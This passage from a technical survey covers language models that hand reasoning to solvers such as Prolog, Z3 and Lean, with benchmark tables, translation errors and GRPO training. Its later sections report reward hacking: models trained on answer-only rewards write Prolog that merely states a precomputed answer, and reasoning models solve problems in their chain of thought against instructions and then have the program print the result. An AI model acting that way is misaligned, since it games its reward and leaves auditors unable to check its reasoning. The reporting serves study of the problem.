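GPT-4 solved all 12 test problems of this type with Prolog, but only one when it reasoned in words. With Prolog, it also solved all 16 word problems like the one about the four ages. In a separate test on variations of these problems, chain-of-thought reasoning solved fewer problems as more quantities depended on one another, and none with four such quantities, while the share solved with Prolog stayed high throughout.

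The last 12 problems describe a game or procedure to carry out, such as filling the seats of a cinema under a distancing rule. GPT-4 solved 66.7 per cent of these with Prolog and 8 per cent when it reasoned in words. Borazjanizadeh and Piantadosi point out that such tasks need little deduction, so the engine contributes less and the model has to write the whole procedure correctly. Procedures are also awkward to write in Prolog, because a variable keeps its value once it has one. A Python program can update a count with `n = n + 1`, but a Prolog program needs a new variable for every new state. Mistakes with variable names were the main reason programs failed to run.

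The gains are large, but the problem sets were very small, and the prompts contained five solved examples of the same type. GPT-3.5 wrote correct constraints for only half of the queue-type problems, so the results also depend on how well the model writes Prolog.

### Training on reordered programs

Yang and colleagues fine-tuned three smaller models, each with 7 billion parameters, to write Prolog. They used the training problems from their dataset, GSM8K-Prolog, which has a Prolog program for every problem in GSM8K. GPT-4 wrote the programs, software kept those that returned the known answer, and people corrected the rest.

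Yang and colleagues also added copies of the programs with the facts and conditions reordered. In pure logic, order has no effect, because "A and B" is equivalent to "B and A". They expected the copies to teach the models that a program is a set of statements rather than a sequence of steps. The table gives the percentage of correct answers on GSM8K.

| Model | Chain of thought | Prolog | Prolog with reordered copies |
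|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2 | 33.8 | 41.5 | 51.0 |
| CodeLlama | 37.5 | 55.0 | 59.0 |
| Mistral | 58.9 | 66.3 | 70.2 |

The gain from Prolog was larger on GSM-Hard, where Mistral rose from 30.8 to 50.6 per cent without reordered copies. The gain from reordering is less certain. Yang and colleagues used 100 held-out problems to choose which version of each model to keep, but reordered copies of the programs for those problems had leaked into the training data. The loss on the 100 problems therefore kept falling, so they kept a late version of the model. Late versions gave more correct answers even without the leak, when the loss was rising. When Yang and colleagues removed the leak and chose each version by accuracy, Llama-2's gain from reordering shrank from 9.5 points to 3.4, with scores of 47.9 per cent for ordinary Prolog and 51.3 per cent with reordered copies.

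Llama-2 did better still, at 55.1 per cent, when they trained it to write Python. They suggest that it had already seen far more Python than Prolog. Most of these problems also have an obvious order of steps, so Prolog's search offers little advantage.

The order of facts and rules can change a Prolog program's result, although Yang and colleagues write that it does not. Their claim holds for programs like Weng's, where the equation could come first because the library waits until Hourly and Minutes have values. Ordinary Prolog arithmetic uses `is`, which needs its values immediately, so a rule that begins with `Pay is Hourly * Minutes / 60` stops with an error. One of the programs that Yang and colleagues' trained Mistral wrote contains both braces and `is`, and would fail in some orders. The order of clauses matters too. The railway program looped because its recursive rule came first,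 whereas with the facts first, the engine would have found the direct connections before it began to loop.

When Yang and colleagues examined 70 of Mistral's faulty programs, all 70 had the wrong logic and only 7 per cent also had a syntax error. In one, Mistral had to add up the lengths of rolls and croissants, given in inches, and baguettes, given in feet. Its program added the numbers without converting them. It also used the name `length`, which Prolog reserves, so the engine rejected it. Repairing the name would have made the program return 2,040 feet instead of the correct 280.

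### A model that suggests and an engine that proves

In AlphaGeometry, which Trieu Trinh and colleagues at Google DeepMind published in *Nature* in January 2024, people, not the language model, write the geometry problem in a formal language. A deduction engine then derives everything it can from the given facts. If this does not prove the goal, the language model suggests adding a point or line, and the engine tries again.

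Suppose the task is to prove that a triangle with two equal sides, AB and AC, has equal angles at B and C. If the engine finds no proof, the model might suggest adding D, the midpoint of BC. The three sides of triangle ABD then equal those of triangle ACD, so the triangles are congruent and the angles at B and C are equal. Choosing D takes some ingenuity because there are infinitely many possible points, while the remaining steps are routine.

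AlphaGeometry solved 25 of 30 problems from the International Mathematical Olympiad. Its deduction engine solved 14 without the language model, and 18 with hand-written rules for choosing extra points to add to the diagram. The language model learned from about 100 million synthetic examples that the engine helped generate.

A bad suggestion does much less damage here than a bad translation, because the engine still checks every step against the original problem. An unhelpful midpoint wastes time but cannot make a false theorem provable. This protection depends on a correct formal statement of the problem, which is what the translating systems most often get wrong when the question is in ordinary English.

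## When calling a solver beats reasoning in words: evidence from 2025 and 2026

In 2023, a theorem prover helped GPT-4 with the simple sentences of ProofWriter but not with the natural English of FOLIO. He and Wang (2025), in *When Do Symbolic Solvers Enhance Reasoning in Large Language Models?*, tested a wider range of problems to find out when a solver helps. GPT-4o either reasoned in words or wrote a program, in Prolog or in Python with a library that solves equations or constraints. In some runs, the prompt included one worked example, which copied each sentence of a problem as a comment, followed by code with the same meaning.

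Three of the datasets contain school maths problems. GSM-Reversed gives the final answer and hides one of the original numbers, and GSM-Hard uses large numbers. In EntailmentBank, the model has to derive a conclusion from several facts in ordinary English. ZebraLogic has 1,000 puzzles about a row of houses. A clue might be that Peter lives directly to the left of the person who eats spaghetti, and the task is to work out each person's name, lunch, favourite colour and so on. The table gives GPT-4o's percentage of correct answers.

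| Problems | Chain of thought | Prolog, no example | Prolog, one example | Python, no example | Python, one example |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 94.6 | 85.8 | – | 87.7 | – |
| GSM-Reversed | 90.3 | 76.2 | 87.8 | 87.6 | 87.5 |
| GSM-Hard | 69.1 | 71.3 | 78.0 | 75.7 | 72.6 |
| EntailmentBank | 81.8 | 27.4 | – | – | – |
| ZebraLogic, easy | 77.9 | 64.6 | 96.8 | 69.7 | 96.4 |
| ZebraLogic, hard | 8.9 | 15.0 | 44.0 | 26.5 | 62.1 |
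| ZebraLogic, all | 28.2 | 28.9 | 58.8 | 38.1 | 71.7 |

The solver helped most when the problem needed a wide search and little unstated knowledge. A puzzle with six houses and six features has about 10^17 possible grids, but each clue translates into a single constraint. When reasoning in words, GPT-4o tended to make one deduction after another without trying values and backtracking. That rarely works on the harder puzzles. In EntailmentBank, by contrast, the deductions are short, but the facts depend on what ordinary words mean and vary in their phrasing. If the same event is written as `absorbs(plants, co2)` in one fact and `absorbed_by(co2, plants)` in another, the two do not unify and the proof fails.

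Solvers also have limits on search. With Prolog, GPT-4o solved 75 per cent of the puzzles with five houses and three features but none of those with five houses and four features. With Python, its score fell only from 70 to 62.5 per cent. One more feature hardly makes the clues harder to translate, so the likelier cause is the search. For each feature added to a five-house puzzle, a simple Prolog program that fills in the whole grid before testing the clues has 120 times as many grids to try.

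CodeLlama-13B, a much weaker model, improved even on GSM8K, from 22.1 per cent when reasoning in words to 38.9 per cent with Python. On ZebraLogic, it scored 35.2 per cent with Python, more than GPT-4o did when reasoning in words.

### Models that reason at length

GPT-4o dates from 2024, before developers commonly trained models to write long chains of thought. Models trained this way, called reasoning models, have changed the comparison between calling a solver and reasoning in words. GPT-4o solved none of the 300 logic puzzles in *Pencil Puzzle Bench* (2026), and the reasoning model o3 solved 3 per cent in early 2025. Scores rose sharply from about November 2025.

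*A Reality Check of Language Models as Formalizers on Constraint Satisfaction Problems* (Amonkar, Kayan and colleagues, 2025) compared the two approaches using four reasoning models, including DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-5. The problems were ZebraLogic puzzles and three kinds of planning: finding a free slot in several calendars, arranging a trip, and meeting friends around a city. In 12 of the 16 combinations of model and problem type, the model did better when it answered directly than when it wrote a program, even when it could revise the program up to five times. He and Wang's results would lead us to expect the opposite, because all four problem types require search.

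The programs also got worse as the number of constraints grew. In 10 of 12 combinations of model and problem type, the success rate on the 20 per cent of problems with the most constraints was less than half the rate on the 20 per cent with the fewest. The solver does the searching, but each extra constraint is another chance for the model to make a translation error. If a model translates each constraint correctly 97 per cent of the time, and the errors are independent, it will translate every constraint correctly in 86 per cent of problems with five constraints but only 54 per cent of problems with twenty.

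A solver can still help if the model has less to write. In *From Natural Language to Exact Cover*, Skaisgiris, Pammer and colleagues (2026) gave models a prepared function for each type of clue in a ZebraLogic puzzle. In a row of three houses, the clue that A is directly left of B becomes two options, with A and B in houses 1 and 2 or in houses 2 and 3, respectively. The solver must choose exactly one option for every clue so that no choices conflict. If it finds no solution, or more than one, the software prompts the model to revise its translation.

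With this system, Devstral Small 2, an open model with 24 billion parameters, solved 97.9 per cent of the puzzles. The best score without tools on the public leaderboard in June 2026 was o3-mini's 91.7 per cent. That model dates from January 2025, so newer reasoning models may well match that 97.9 per cent without tools.

Skaisgiris and colleagues also ran the open models without a solver. Qwen3-30B scored 70.9 per cent when reasoning in words and 95.0 per cent with the solver, but each answer was limited to 4,096 tokens, which is very little for long reasoning. The limit mattered even with the solver. gpt-oss-20b solved 33.5 per cent of the largest ZebraLogic puzzles under that limit, but 94.2 per cent of a set of still larger puzzles when allowed 30,720 tokens.

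The clearest evidence for the solver comes from the 400 puzzles in this larger collection, which have up to eight houses and ten features. With 30,720 tokens and the solver, gpt-oss-20b solved 84.75 per cent of them. Without the solver, it ran out of tokens on every puzzle before reaching an answer.

### Programs that repeat the model's own answer

A reasoning model may also solve the problem in words before it writes the program. Amonkar, Mohan and colleagues (2026), in *Solver-Like Behavior in Large Language Models as Formalizers*, studied 2,000 programs by three open reasoning models and the reasoning before each one. Although the prompt instructed the models to leave the solving to the program, they tried out values for the unknowns in 85 per cent of the chains of thought, often until they reached a full answer. This used 24 per cent of all the reasoning tokens, and most of the programs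 then computed the answer again.

Of the programs that ran, about 9 per cent took some or all of their answer from the chain of thought. At worst, the program only printed that answer, which leaves an auditor nothing to check. When the answer in the chain of thought was wrong, all 19 programs that only printed it were wrong, while 32 per cent of the 84 programs that did their own search found a correct answer. When the answer in the chain of thought was right, testing the output could not distinguish the two kinds of program.

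Warnings in the prompt reduced this behaviour by only about a quarter. Hiding the values from the model worked much better. The model saw placeholders, such as Person1 being busy from T1 to T2, and the program received the actual names and times only when it ran. This removed 97 per cent of the tokens spent on solving. Accuracy rose by 2.6 points, which could be due to chance. The method works only when a problem's values can be separated cleanly from its structure, and Amonkar and colleagues used it only for calendars and meetings.

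### What goes wrong in translation

Syntax errors are the easiest to detect, and they are common in Prolog. Without a worked example, GPT-4o wrote Prolog programs that solved 49 per cent of GSM-Hard problems on the first attempt and 71 per cent within ten attempts. After ten attempts, it still had no working program for 80 of the 1,319 problems. With a worked example, it solved 73 per cent on the first attempt.

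Other programs run but contain a wrong detail. In the planning problems, models sometimes treated a start time as an end time, or gave a meeting time as 9:16 instead of 9:18. Amonkar and colleagues examined a sample of faulty programs by hand and traced 95 per cent of Qwen3's semantic errors to a wrongly stated constraint. Omitted constraints were much less common.

Missing common knowledge is harder to see, because the text does not contain it either. In *Beyond Compilation*, Zhang, Gallardo Candela and colleagues (2026) had models translate statements from mathematics textbooks into Lean, a language for theorems and proofs that a computer can check. One statement is that a nonempty set of square matrices contains the identity matrix if it is closed under products and inverses. The textbook leaves unstated the assumption that every matrix in the set has an inverse, and the translation omitted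 it too. Lean's mathematical library defines the inverse of a matrix that has no inverse as the zero matrix. The translated statement is therefore false, because the set containing only the zero matrix meets all the conditions but does not contain the identity.

A scope error attaches a condition to the wrong thing. Suppose "the host liked every guest's gift" is translated as "for every guest, there is some gift that the host liked." The translation is true even if the host liked only one gift. Zhang and colleagues found an error of this kind in a theorem about functions that send every loop to a loop that can shrink to a point. The Lean version required only that, for every loop, some shrinkable loop exists. One always does, because a loop that never leaves its starting point is shrinkable, so the condition doesn't exclude any functions.

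### Why a program that runs can still be wrong

*Validating Autoformalized Specifications via Contrapuntal Languages* (2026) defines what makes a formula a faithful translation of a text. The text describes a set of intended results, and the formula allows a set of results. The formula is sound if it allows only intended results, complete if it allows all of them, and faithful if it is both sound and complete. A computer can often check whether two formulas allow the same results, but it can't compare a formula with the user's intention, which exists only in the user's mind.

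In the paper's example, a program has to find the last number in a list that is smaller than the one before it and return its position, counting from 0, or −1 if there is none. For the list 6, 0, 1, 2, 3, the answer is 1. One formula is complete but unsound, because it allows both 1 and −1 for this list. Another is sound but incomplete, because it gives the right position when there is one but rejects −1 for a list that never decreases. A solver can process both formulas.

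*The Faithfulness Gap* (2026) points out that trying to prove the translated statement can expose it as false, but even a successful proof does not show that it is the statement the author intended.

Zhang and colleagues measured the difference between valid and faithful translations on 227 university-level statements. An agent based on GPT-5.2, with search tools and access to Lean's error messages, produced valid Lean for 87.2 per cent of the statements, but two language models acting as judges accepted the translations of only 57.7 per cent as faithful. Human reviewers examined all 67 translations that were valid but rejected, and agreed that 54 were wrong, or 23.8 per cent of all the statements. Repairing a statement until Lean accepts it can change its meaning. Access to the error messages raised the share of valid translations by 49.3 percentage points on average, but the share that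 the judges accepted by only 27.2.

Newer models do much better. With no tools and a single attempt, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 produced valid Lean for 94.3 and 96.0 per cent of the statements. GPT-5.2, the only judge, accepted translations of 83.3 per cent of the statements from each model, compared with 20.7 per cent from its own single attempts. It rejected 54 of the two models' valid translations, but two other models, including Claude Opus 5.5 itself, reviewed these more closely and found real errors in only four. Nobody reviewed the accepted translations, and GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 may have seen the textbooks in training, so their true error rate is unknown.

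*Faithful Autoformalization via Roundtrip Verification and Repair* (2026) uses another check, which needs no judge. A language model translates the text into a formula, translates the formula back into English, and turns that English into a second formula. An SMT solver then tests whether the two formulas are equivalent. A mismatch shows that at least one of the three steps changed the meaning. A match is weaker evidence, because if the first step drops a condition and the other two are accurate, both formulas lack the condition and the solver finds them equivalent.

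All these checks reduce the number of undetected errors, but when a translation is important, someone who understands the text still has to read the formula.

### Leaving some clauses in words

Some texts have a logical structure but contain terms that no one can define formally. Oh, Stern and colleagues (2026), in *Neurosymbolic Language Reasoning as Satisfiability Modulo Theory*, use the example of a content moderation policy. It calls a message disruptive if the message addresses a group (C1), the policy protects that group (C2), and the message shows bias (C3), violence (C4) or genocidal intent (C5). Their system, Logitext, keeps each clause in English and formalises only the connections between them:

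disruptive = C1 and C2 and (C3 or C4 or C5)

To classify a message, a language model decides whether each clause is true, and the SMT solver Z3 combines the answers. Logitext can also work in the other direction and write test messages for the policy. Suppose a moderator wants an example of a disruptive message without violence or genocidal intent:

1. Z3 looks for truth values that satisfy the formula with C4 and C5 false. The only possibility is that C1, C2 and C3 are all true.
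2. A language model writes a message to fit these values.
3. The language model judges the message against each clause. If a clause comes out wrong, it revises the message, with a list of the clauses that failed.
4. If several revisions fail, Z3 excludes this combination of truth values and looks for another. Here there is none, so Logitext reports that it found no solution.

The solver helps most when the task is to find every case. The short formula above has seven combinations that make a message disruptive, but the policies in the tests had up to 22 clauses and far more combinations. GPT-5 on its own missed over 99 per cent of the combinations that Z3 could list. Classifying a single message needs no such search, and stronger models gained less from the solver on that task.

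Oh and colleagues tested Logitext on ten legal and general language classification tasks, with 50 or 100 examples each. It was more accurate than a few-shot prompt on seven of them. On one legal task, however, it scored 33 per cent, compared with 72 per cent for the few-shot prompt. Having the model write and run a program was worse than the few-shot prompt on nine of the ten tasks, which fits He and Wang's finding about problems that depend on unstated knowledge.

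Logitext made some mistakes because the model misjudged a single clause, although it answered correctly when it read the whole text at once. Other mistakes came from the annotations that mark the logical structure. A list such as "x, y and z" may give examples, any one of which is enough, but the annotation made every item a requirement. Z3 guarantees only that the verdict follows from the model's judgments and the annotated formula.

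### Choosing the engine before the model runs

A model with several solvers has to decide when to call each one and then write the call correctly. *Neurosymbolic Routing for Reliable Reasoning on Resource-Constrained Edge Devices* (Sadhu, Velasquez and Chen, 2026) moves this decision out of the language model. The system runs Phi-4-mini, a 3.8-billion-parameter model, on a Raspberry Pi, a small, cheap computer. It sends arithmetic, algebra and simple logic to three exact engines and leaves only word problems to the model.

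The router first replaces each word with one of 12 types. "Calculate 4 + 3" becomes command, number, operator, number. A finite automaton then reads the types in order, moving between a fixed set of states, and accepts or rejects the sequence as arithmetic. Other automata recognise logic, algebra and word problems. An algorithm called L\* built the automata by generating sequences, checking whether each belonged to the category, and correcting its mistakes on 40 labelled questions. Routing a question takes less than 0.05 milliseconds.

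On 100 new questions, the router always chose the right category, and the whole system answered 98.3 per cent correctly. A tool-calling agent with the same model and the same engines scored 58.7 per cent.

| System | Arithmetic | Algebra | Logic | Word problems | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Router, up to 512 tokens for word problems | 100 | 100 | 100 | 93 | 98.3 |
| Router, up to 30 tokens | 100 | 100 | 100 | 12 | 78.0 |
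| Tool-calling agent | 95 | 76 | 59 | 5 | 58.7 |
| Model writes a Python program | 96 | 88 | 16 | 88 | 72.0 |

More than half of the 40-point difference between the router and the agent comes from word problems, which the router does not send to a solver. The agent had to answer them with a single tool call, while the model behind the router could write up to 512 tokens of reasoning. The benefit of routing itself is clearer in the other three columns, where the agent often failed to call the logic engine or wrote a faulty call for algebra.

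The routing task was also easy. The arithmetic and algebra questions came from one collection of formatted questions, the logic questions from RuleTaker and the word problems from GSM8K, so the categories looked quite different. A set of hand-written patterns sorted them perfectly too. Sadhu and colleagues acknowledge that the test is small and that unusual wording could mislead the router.

*SymbolLKG* (Fan, Xiong and colleagues, 2026) addresses harder problems, where the choice is between solvers. A language model first extracts the facts, rules and constraints from a text. The system then sends problems with many constraints to Z3, those with rules but no numbers to the theorem prover Prover9, and simple questions about relations to the logic engine Pyke. It averaged 78.7 per cent on five logic datasets, compared with 74.5 for Logic-LM, which chooses a solver for each dataset. Its largest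 gains over Logic-LM were on PrOntoQA (100 per cent, up from 83.2) and law school admission questions (57.9, up from 43.0). It did worse than Logic-LM on FOLIO and ProofWriter, by 7.5 and 6.1 points. The scores for Logic-LM match those published for GPT-4 in 2023, whereas *SymbolLKG* used Llama 3.3, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of routing.

### What a proof checker guarantees

Translation matters less when people have already settled the formal statement and the AI only has to prove it. Lean's core, unlike Prolog's, does not search for a proof. A person or an AI system supplies one, and a small program called the kernel checks every step. The proof's validity therefore doesn't depend on who or what wrote it.

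Sophie Huiberts reported in *The poly Hirsch conjecture is solved!* (November 2026) that OpenAI released an AI-generated disproof of the polynomial Hirsch conjecture on 24 November 2026, and that the proof passed verification in Lean. The conjecture concerns polyhedra, shapes with flat faces, in any number of dimensions. It held that a path of edges joins any two corners, and that the number of edges needed grows no faster than some fixed power of the number of faces.

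The check establishes that the formal statement follows from Lean's axioms and the definitions in the file, but not that the statement is the negation of the Hirsch conjecture. A disproof has to show that every fixed power fails for some polyhedron, and Lean would also accept a correct proof of the much weaker result that one particular power fails. A mathematician therefore has to read the final statement and the definitions of polyhedron, edge and path behind it. The reader must also confirm that the proof adds no axioms of its own and never uses `sorry`, a keyword that makes Lean accept a step without proof. This takes far less work than checking the whole argument by hand.

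## Training a model by running its Prolog programs, 2017 to 2026

Yang and colleagues needed a correct program for every training problem before they could fine-tune a model to write Prolog. Final answers are much easier to collect. With only those answers, developers can have a model write several programs for each problem, run them, and train the model to raise the probability of those that returned the right result. Researchers call this reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, in which a model trains on its own attempts, scored by an automatic check.

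### How a reward replaces the gradient

In the example of the blurred family record, the training signal vanished because the software always picked the higher-scoring name, `bob`. Suppose it instead picks a name at random, using the scores as probabilities: 0.51 for `bob` and 0.49 for `rob`. If the correct answer, Eve, earns a reward of 1 and Cal earns 0, the average reward is 0.49, the probability of picking `rob`. This average rises smoothly with the score of `rob`, so it has a useful gradient even though the engine does not.

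DeepProbLog would compute this average exactly, but a language model can write far too many different programs for that, so the software estimates the gradient from a few samples. The formula is

∇*J* = Σ_z *P*(*z*) · (*R*(*z*) − *B*) · ∇log *P*(*z*)

Here *J* is the average reward on one question, *z* is a program, *P*(*z*) is the probability that the model writes it, and *R*(*z*) is its reward. *B* is a baseline, usually the average reward. The last factor is the change in the weights that would make the program more likely. Ordinary backpropagation can compute this factor because log *P*(*z*) is the sum of the logarithms of the token probabilities. The engine contributes only the number *R*(*z*), so the engine does not have to be differentiable. Ronald Williams published this method, the score-function gradient, in 1992 under the name REINFORCE.

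Subtracting the baseline leaves the average gradient unchanged but makes the estimates less noisy. In the family example, *B* is 0.49. A sample of `rob` then counts as 1 − 0.49 = 0.51 and becomes more likely, while a sample of `bob` counts as −0.49 and becomes less likely. Without the baseline, a sample of `bob` would count as 0 and have no effect.

Unlike the substitute gradients for solver layers, this estimate is unbiased, so its average over many samples approaches the true gradient of the average reward, whatever engine produces the result. But it can require a very large number of samples when few programs receive any reward.

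### Neural Symbolic Machines

*Neural Symbolic Machines* (Liang, Berant and colleagues, 2016), presented at a conference in 2017, made the first major use of the method to turn questions into programs. The task was like CHILL's, but the database was Freebase, with 82 million entries and 23,000 relations. A network reads an English question and writes a short program in a language based on Lisp. To find the largest city in the US, for example, the program collects all the US cities, saves the list under a variable, and picks the city with the largest population. The training data were about 3,000 questions with their answers, without the correct programs.

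While the network is still writing a program, the interpreter also runs each finished part and lists the tokens that could come next without causing an error. If the program is about to follow a relation from a list of cities, the network can choose only relations that Freebase records for at least one of those cities. This reduces the choice from 23,000 relations to fewer than 100 on average.

Even so, the score-function gradient alone worked badly. Liang and colleagues' system scored only 47.8 out of 100 on validation questions, measured by F1, which penalises both wrong and missing answers. To see why, suppose the one correct program has a probability of 0.001 and all the others get zero reward. The average reward is then 0.001, so a wrong program counts as −0.001 and hardly moves the weights. The correct program counts as almost 1, but the formula multiplies this by its probability of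 0.001, so the network learns almost nothing from either.

They solved this by searching for good programs first:

1. The network searches widely, keeping the 100 most probable candidates at each step. The software stores the best program it has found so far for each question.
2. The network trains on the stored programs with the usual loss, as if an expert had written them. The search and the training then alternate several times.
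3. A new network starts from random weights and trains with the score-function gradient. The stored program for each question always gets at least a tenth of the total weight, so it cannot drop out of sight.

With all three steps, the validation score rose to 67.2. A network trained only on the stored programs scored 60.1. On the test questions, the full system scored 69.0, compared with 66.8 for the best earlier system trained on answers alone. That earlier system scored 71.7 when it had access to programs written by people, so the full system closed nearly half of the gap between the earlier system's two scores.

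Some of the stored programs gave the right answer by accident, through the same kind of reasoning shortcut as the digit reader. If a person died in the town where they were born, a program that looks up the place of birth correctly answers a question about the place of death. It earns the full reward but gives wrong answers about people who died elsewhere.

### Comparing attempts in groups

More recent work mostly starts from a pretrained language model, which can already write some correct programs, so a separate search is less necessary. Training also needs a baseline for every problem, which older methods get by training a second network to predict the reward. Group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which researchers at the Chinese company DeepSeek introduced in 2024, does not use this second network. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) explains that the network is typically as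 large as the model itself, and that GRPO instead estimates the baseline from the scores of a group of attempts at the same problem.

Pennino, Raimondi and colleagues (2025), in *From Reasoning to Code*, used GRPO to teach models to write Prolog. They run each program in SWI-Prolog and give a reward of 1 for the right answer, −1 for a wrong one, −0.5 for a program that fails with an error, and −0.1 if there is no result within five seconds. (A program can also earn points for its layout, which the following example leaves out.) Suppose the model writes four programs for one problem:

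| Program | Reward | Advantage |
|---|---|---|
| Right answer | 1 | 0.98 |
| Right answer | 1 | 0.98 |
| Wrong answer | −1 | −1.26 |
| Syntax error | −0.5 | −0.70 |

A program's advantage is its reward minus the group's average reward, divided by the group's standard deviation. Here the average is 0.125 and the standard deviation is 0.893, so a correct program gets (1 − 0.125) / 0.893 = 0.98. Training then makes each program more or less likely in proportion to its advantage. GRPO also limits how far one update can change a token's probability. It usually includes a KL penalty, which grows as the model's probabilities move away from those of a fixed reference model, normally the model as it was before this training.

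If all four programs are correct, or all four are wrong in the same way, every reward equals the average and every advantage is zero. *Rewarding the Unlikely* (2025) notes that only the KL penalty then has any gradient, and its training method sets such groups aside until it has enough useful ones for an update. The model therefore learns very little from a problem it almost never solves. At a success rate of 1 per cent, only about 4 per cent of groups of four contain a correct program.

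Scoring attempts relative to each other can also reward a bad program for being better than the other attempts. Suppose a harder problem produces two wrong answers, a syntax error and a program that loops until the time limit. The rewards are −1, −1, −0.5 and −0.1, and the looping program gets an advantage of 1.46. Training would push the model towards this program more strongly than towards either correct program in the table. Pennino and colleagues chose these values to encourage programs that run, but when the model cannot yet solve a problem, an endless loop earns the highest reward it can get.

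### A model that got worse with training

Pennino and colleagues trained four sizes of Qwen2.5-Coder, an open model for writing programs, on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems. Their main measure is pass@4, the share of problems for which at least one of four programs gives the right answer. The table shows pass@4 for the largest model, with 7 billion parameters, before training and after 1,500 steps. The prompt contained either zero or one worked example.

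| Training | No example | One example |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.637 | 0.814 |
| GRPO with the KL penalty | 0.667 | 0.672 |
| The same, with a reward for longer reasoning | 0.780 | 0.856 |
| Reward for longer reasoning, no KL penalty | 0.882 | 0.893 |

With one example in the prompt, ordinary GRPO made the model much worse. Its responses had shrunk to about 41 tokens, leaving little room for reasoning before the program. Pennino and colleagues think the KL penalty kept the model too close to its original behavior to learn a very different kind of language. They added a reward of 1 for reasoning of about 90 to 130 tokens, the same as for a correct answer, and then removed the KL penalty.

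The table does not support their explanation well. The penalty holds the model near its starting point, where it scored 0.814, so it is an odd cause for a fall to 0.672. The reward for longer reasoning raised the score to 0.856 with the penalty still in place, and removing the penalty added only 0.037. No run removed the penalty alone. Without an example in the prompt, removing the penalty made a larger difference, 0.102, but the short answers seem to have been the main problem.

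A pass@4 of 0.893 is also less impressive than it sounds. If the four tries are independent, a model that succeeds on 43 per cent of single tries can reach this score. The true single-try rate may be much higher, but it cannot be calculated from pass@4 alone, and a user who doesn't know the answer cannot tell which of the four programs to trust. Pennino and colleagues also compare the 0.893 with 0.873 for an untrained 32-billion-parameter model of the same family, but that model had no example in its prompt. When neither model has an example, the trained model leads by 0.882 to 0.873.

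The improvement carried over to harder problems. On a set of GSM8K problems with altered numbers and two extra conditions, pass@4 with no example in the prompt rose from 0.298 to 0.673. Pennino and colleagues also tried the models on 20 standard programming tasks, such as sorting a list or placing queens on a chessboard, which need recursion and backtracking more than arithmetic. The 7B model peaked at 0.46 on these tasks, after 500 steps of ordinary GRPO with one example in the prompt.

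### Correct answers with almost no Prolog

Some of the programs in Pennino and colleagues' study contained no reasoning. One consisted of the fact `shoe_budget(104).` and the query `shoe_budget(X)`. The model had worked out the number outside the program and used Prolog only to print it. Such a program receives the same reward as one that derives the number from the facts of the problem.

Mellgren and colleagues studied this behaviour systematically by training Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, a general model with 3 billion parameters, with GRPO on 1,750 GSM8K problems. Their simplest reward gives 2 points for the right answer, 1 for a wrong number and 0.5 for a program that runs without producing a number, plus smaller amounts for Prolog syntax and layout. A more complex reward also gives credit to programs that resemble a reference solution, define their own facts and contain equations, and it cuts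 the structure score by 80 per cent if the program just states the answer.

They combined these rewards with several prompts. The structured prompt requires numbered reasoning steps followed by a program. The self-checking prompt adds an instruction to review the reasoning before writing the program. The declarative prompt requires the model to turn every number in the problem into a named fact, such as `days(5)`, and to calculate only with those facts.

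The table gives results in per cent on 375 validation problems. The model could try up to 20 times per problem, and the software accepted the first program that returned a number, right or wrong. A program counts as structurally valid if it defines at least one fact or rule besides the final `solve` rule and contains at least one equation for the constraint library. The last column compares the program's wording and names with those in the reference solution.

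| Prompt | Reward | Right answers | Structurally valid | Similar to reference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Structured | Simplest | 89.87 | 1.60 | 8.27 |
| Declarative | Simplest | 66.93 | 94.67 | 59.73 |
| Structured | Elaborate | 83.73 | 89.60 | 40.00 |
| Self-checking | Simplest | 88.53 | 1.33 | 2.93 |
| Self-checking | Elaborate | 87.73 | 91.47 | 26.13 |

The most accurate model had almost stopped using Prolog for reasoning. In one problem, Louise needs 60 cakes and has baked half of them. She bakes half of the remainder today and a third of what is then left tomorrow. The model worked through all this in English, arrived at 10, and wrote:

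```
:- use_module(library(clpq)).
solve(C) :- C = 10.
```

Mellgren and colleagues call this reward hacking, which means earning a high reward without doing what the designers intended. They wanted the model to reach the right answer by reasoning in Prolog, but the simplest reward depends only on the answer. Reasoning in English earns just as much and leaves fewer chances for a mistake in the program. The answers are still correct, but an auditor has nothing to check in the program, as with the reasoning models' programs that only printed an answer. The English text may not reflect how the model reached its answer either.

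A comparison with supervised fine-tuning suggests that reinforcement learning itself caused the change. When the same base model was trained to imitate the reference programs, 64.27 per cent of its programs were structurally valid, but it got 21.60 per cent of the answers right on a single try. With GRPO and the simplest reward, 1.07 per cent of its programs were structurally valid, and it got 85.33 per cent of the answers right.

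Mellgren and colleagues conclude that accuracy trades off against auditability, meaning how easily a person can check the reasoning. The trade-off is largest in the first two rows of the table, but both rows use the same reward, so the difference between them comes from the prompt. The loss of accuracy is much smaller in the last two rows. With the self-checking prompt, the elaborate reward raised structural validity from 1.33 to 91.47 per cent and lowered accuracy by less than one point. On a single try, the elaborate reward lowered accuracy by 2.4 points with this prompt but by 21 points with the structured one. The trade-off therefore depends heavily on the combination of prompt and reward.

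Structural validity is also a weak test of auditability. A program can pass with one irrelevant fact and one equation, and the self-checking programs resembled the reference solutions much less than the declarative ones did. Even facts that look right can be wrong. In a declarative program about a man called Walter, the model wrote `working_days(Walter, 5)`. Capitalized names are variables in Prolog, so this fact means that everyone works five days. The program still returns the right amount because it mentions only one person.

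### Compared with reasoning in words

After training on all 7,473 GSM8K training problems, the most accurate configuration scored 80.21 per cent on the official test with up to 20 tries and 75.28 per cent with one. Mellgren and colleagues give no score in their main tables for the same model, Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, without Prolog. The model's developers had reported 86.7 per cent when it reasoned in words, before any of this training. The prompts and settings differed, so the exact gap means little, but there is no sign that learning to use Prolog made the model better at school maths.

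That fits the evidence from larger models, which also tend to do better reasoning in words when a problem has an obvious order of steps. It is also expected with programs like the one about Louise's cakes, where the model still did the reasoning in English and the program only added another place to make a mistake.

Mellgren and colleagues also tested the trained model on multiple-choice science questions, where it scored 58.13 per cent, slightly above a maths model with 7 billion parameters. But the trained model only had to choose an option and write its number in Prolog, and they acknowledge that this mainly tests whether it can write a valid program around an answer.

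### Checking more than the answer

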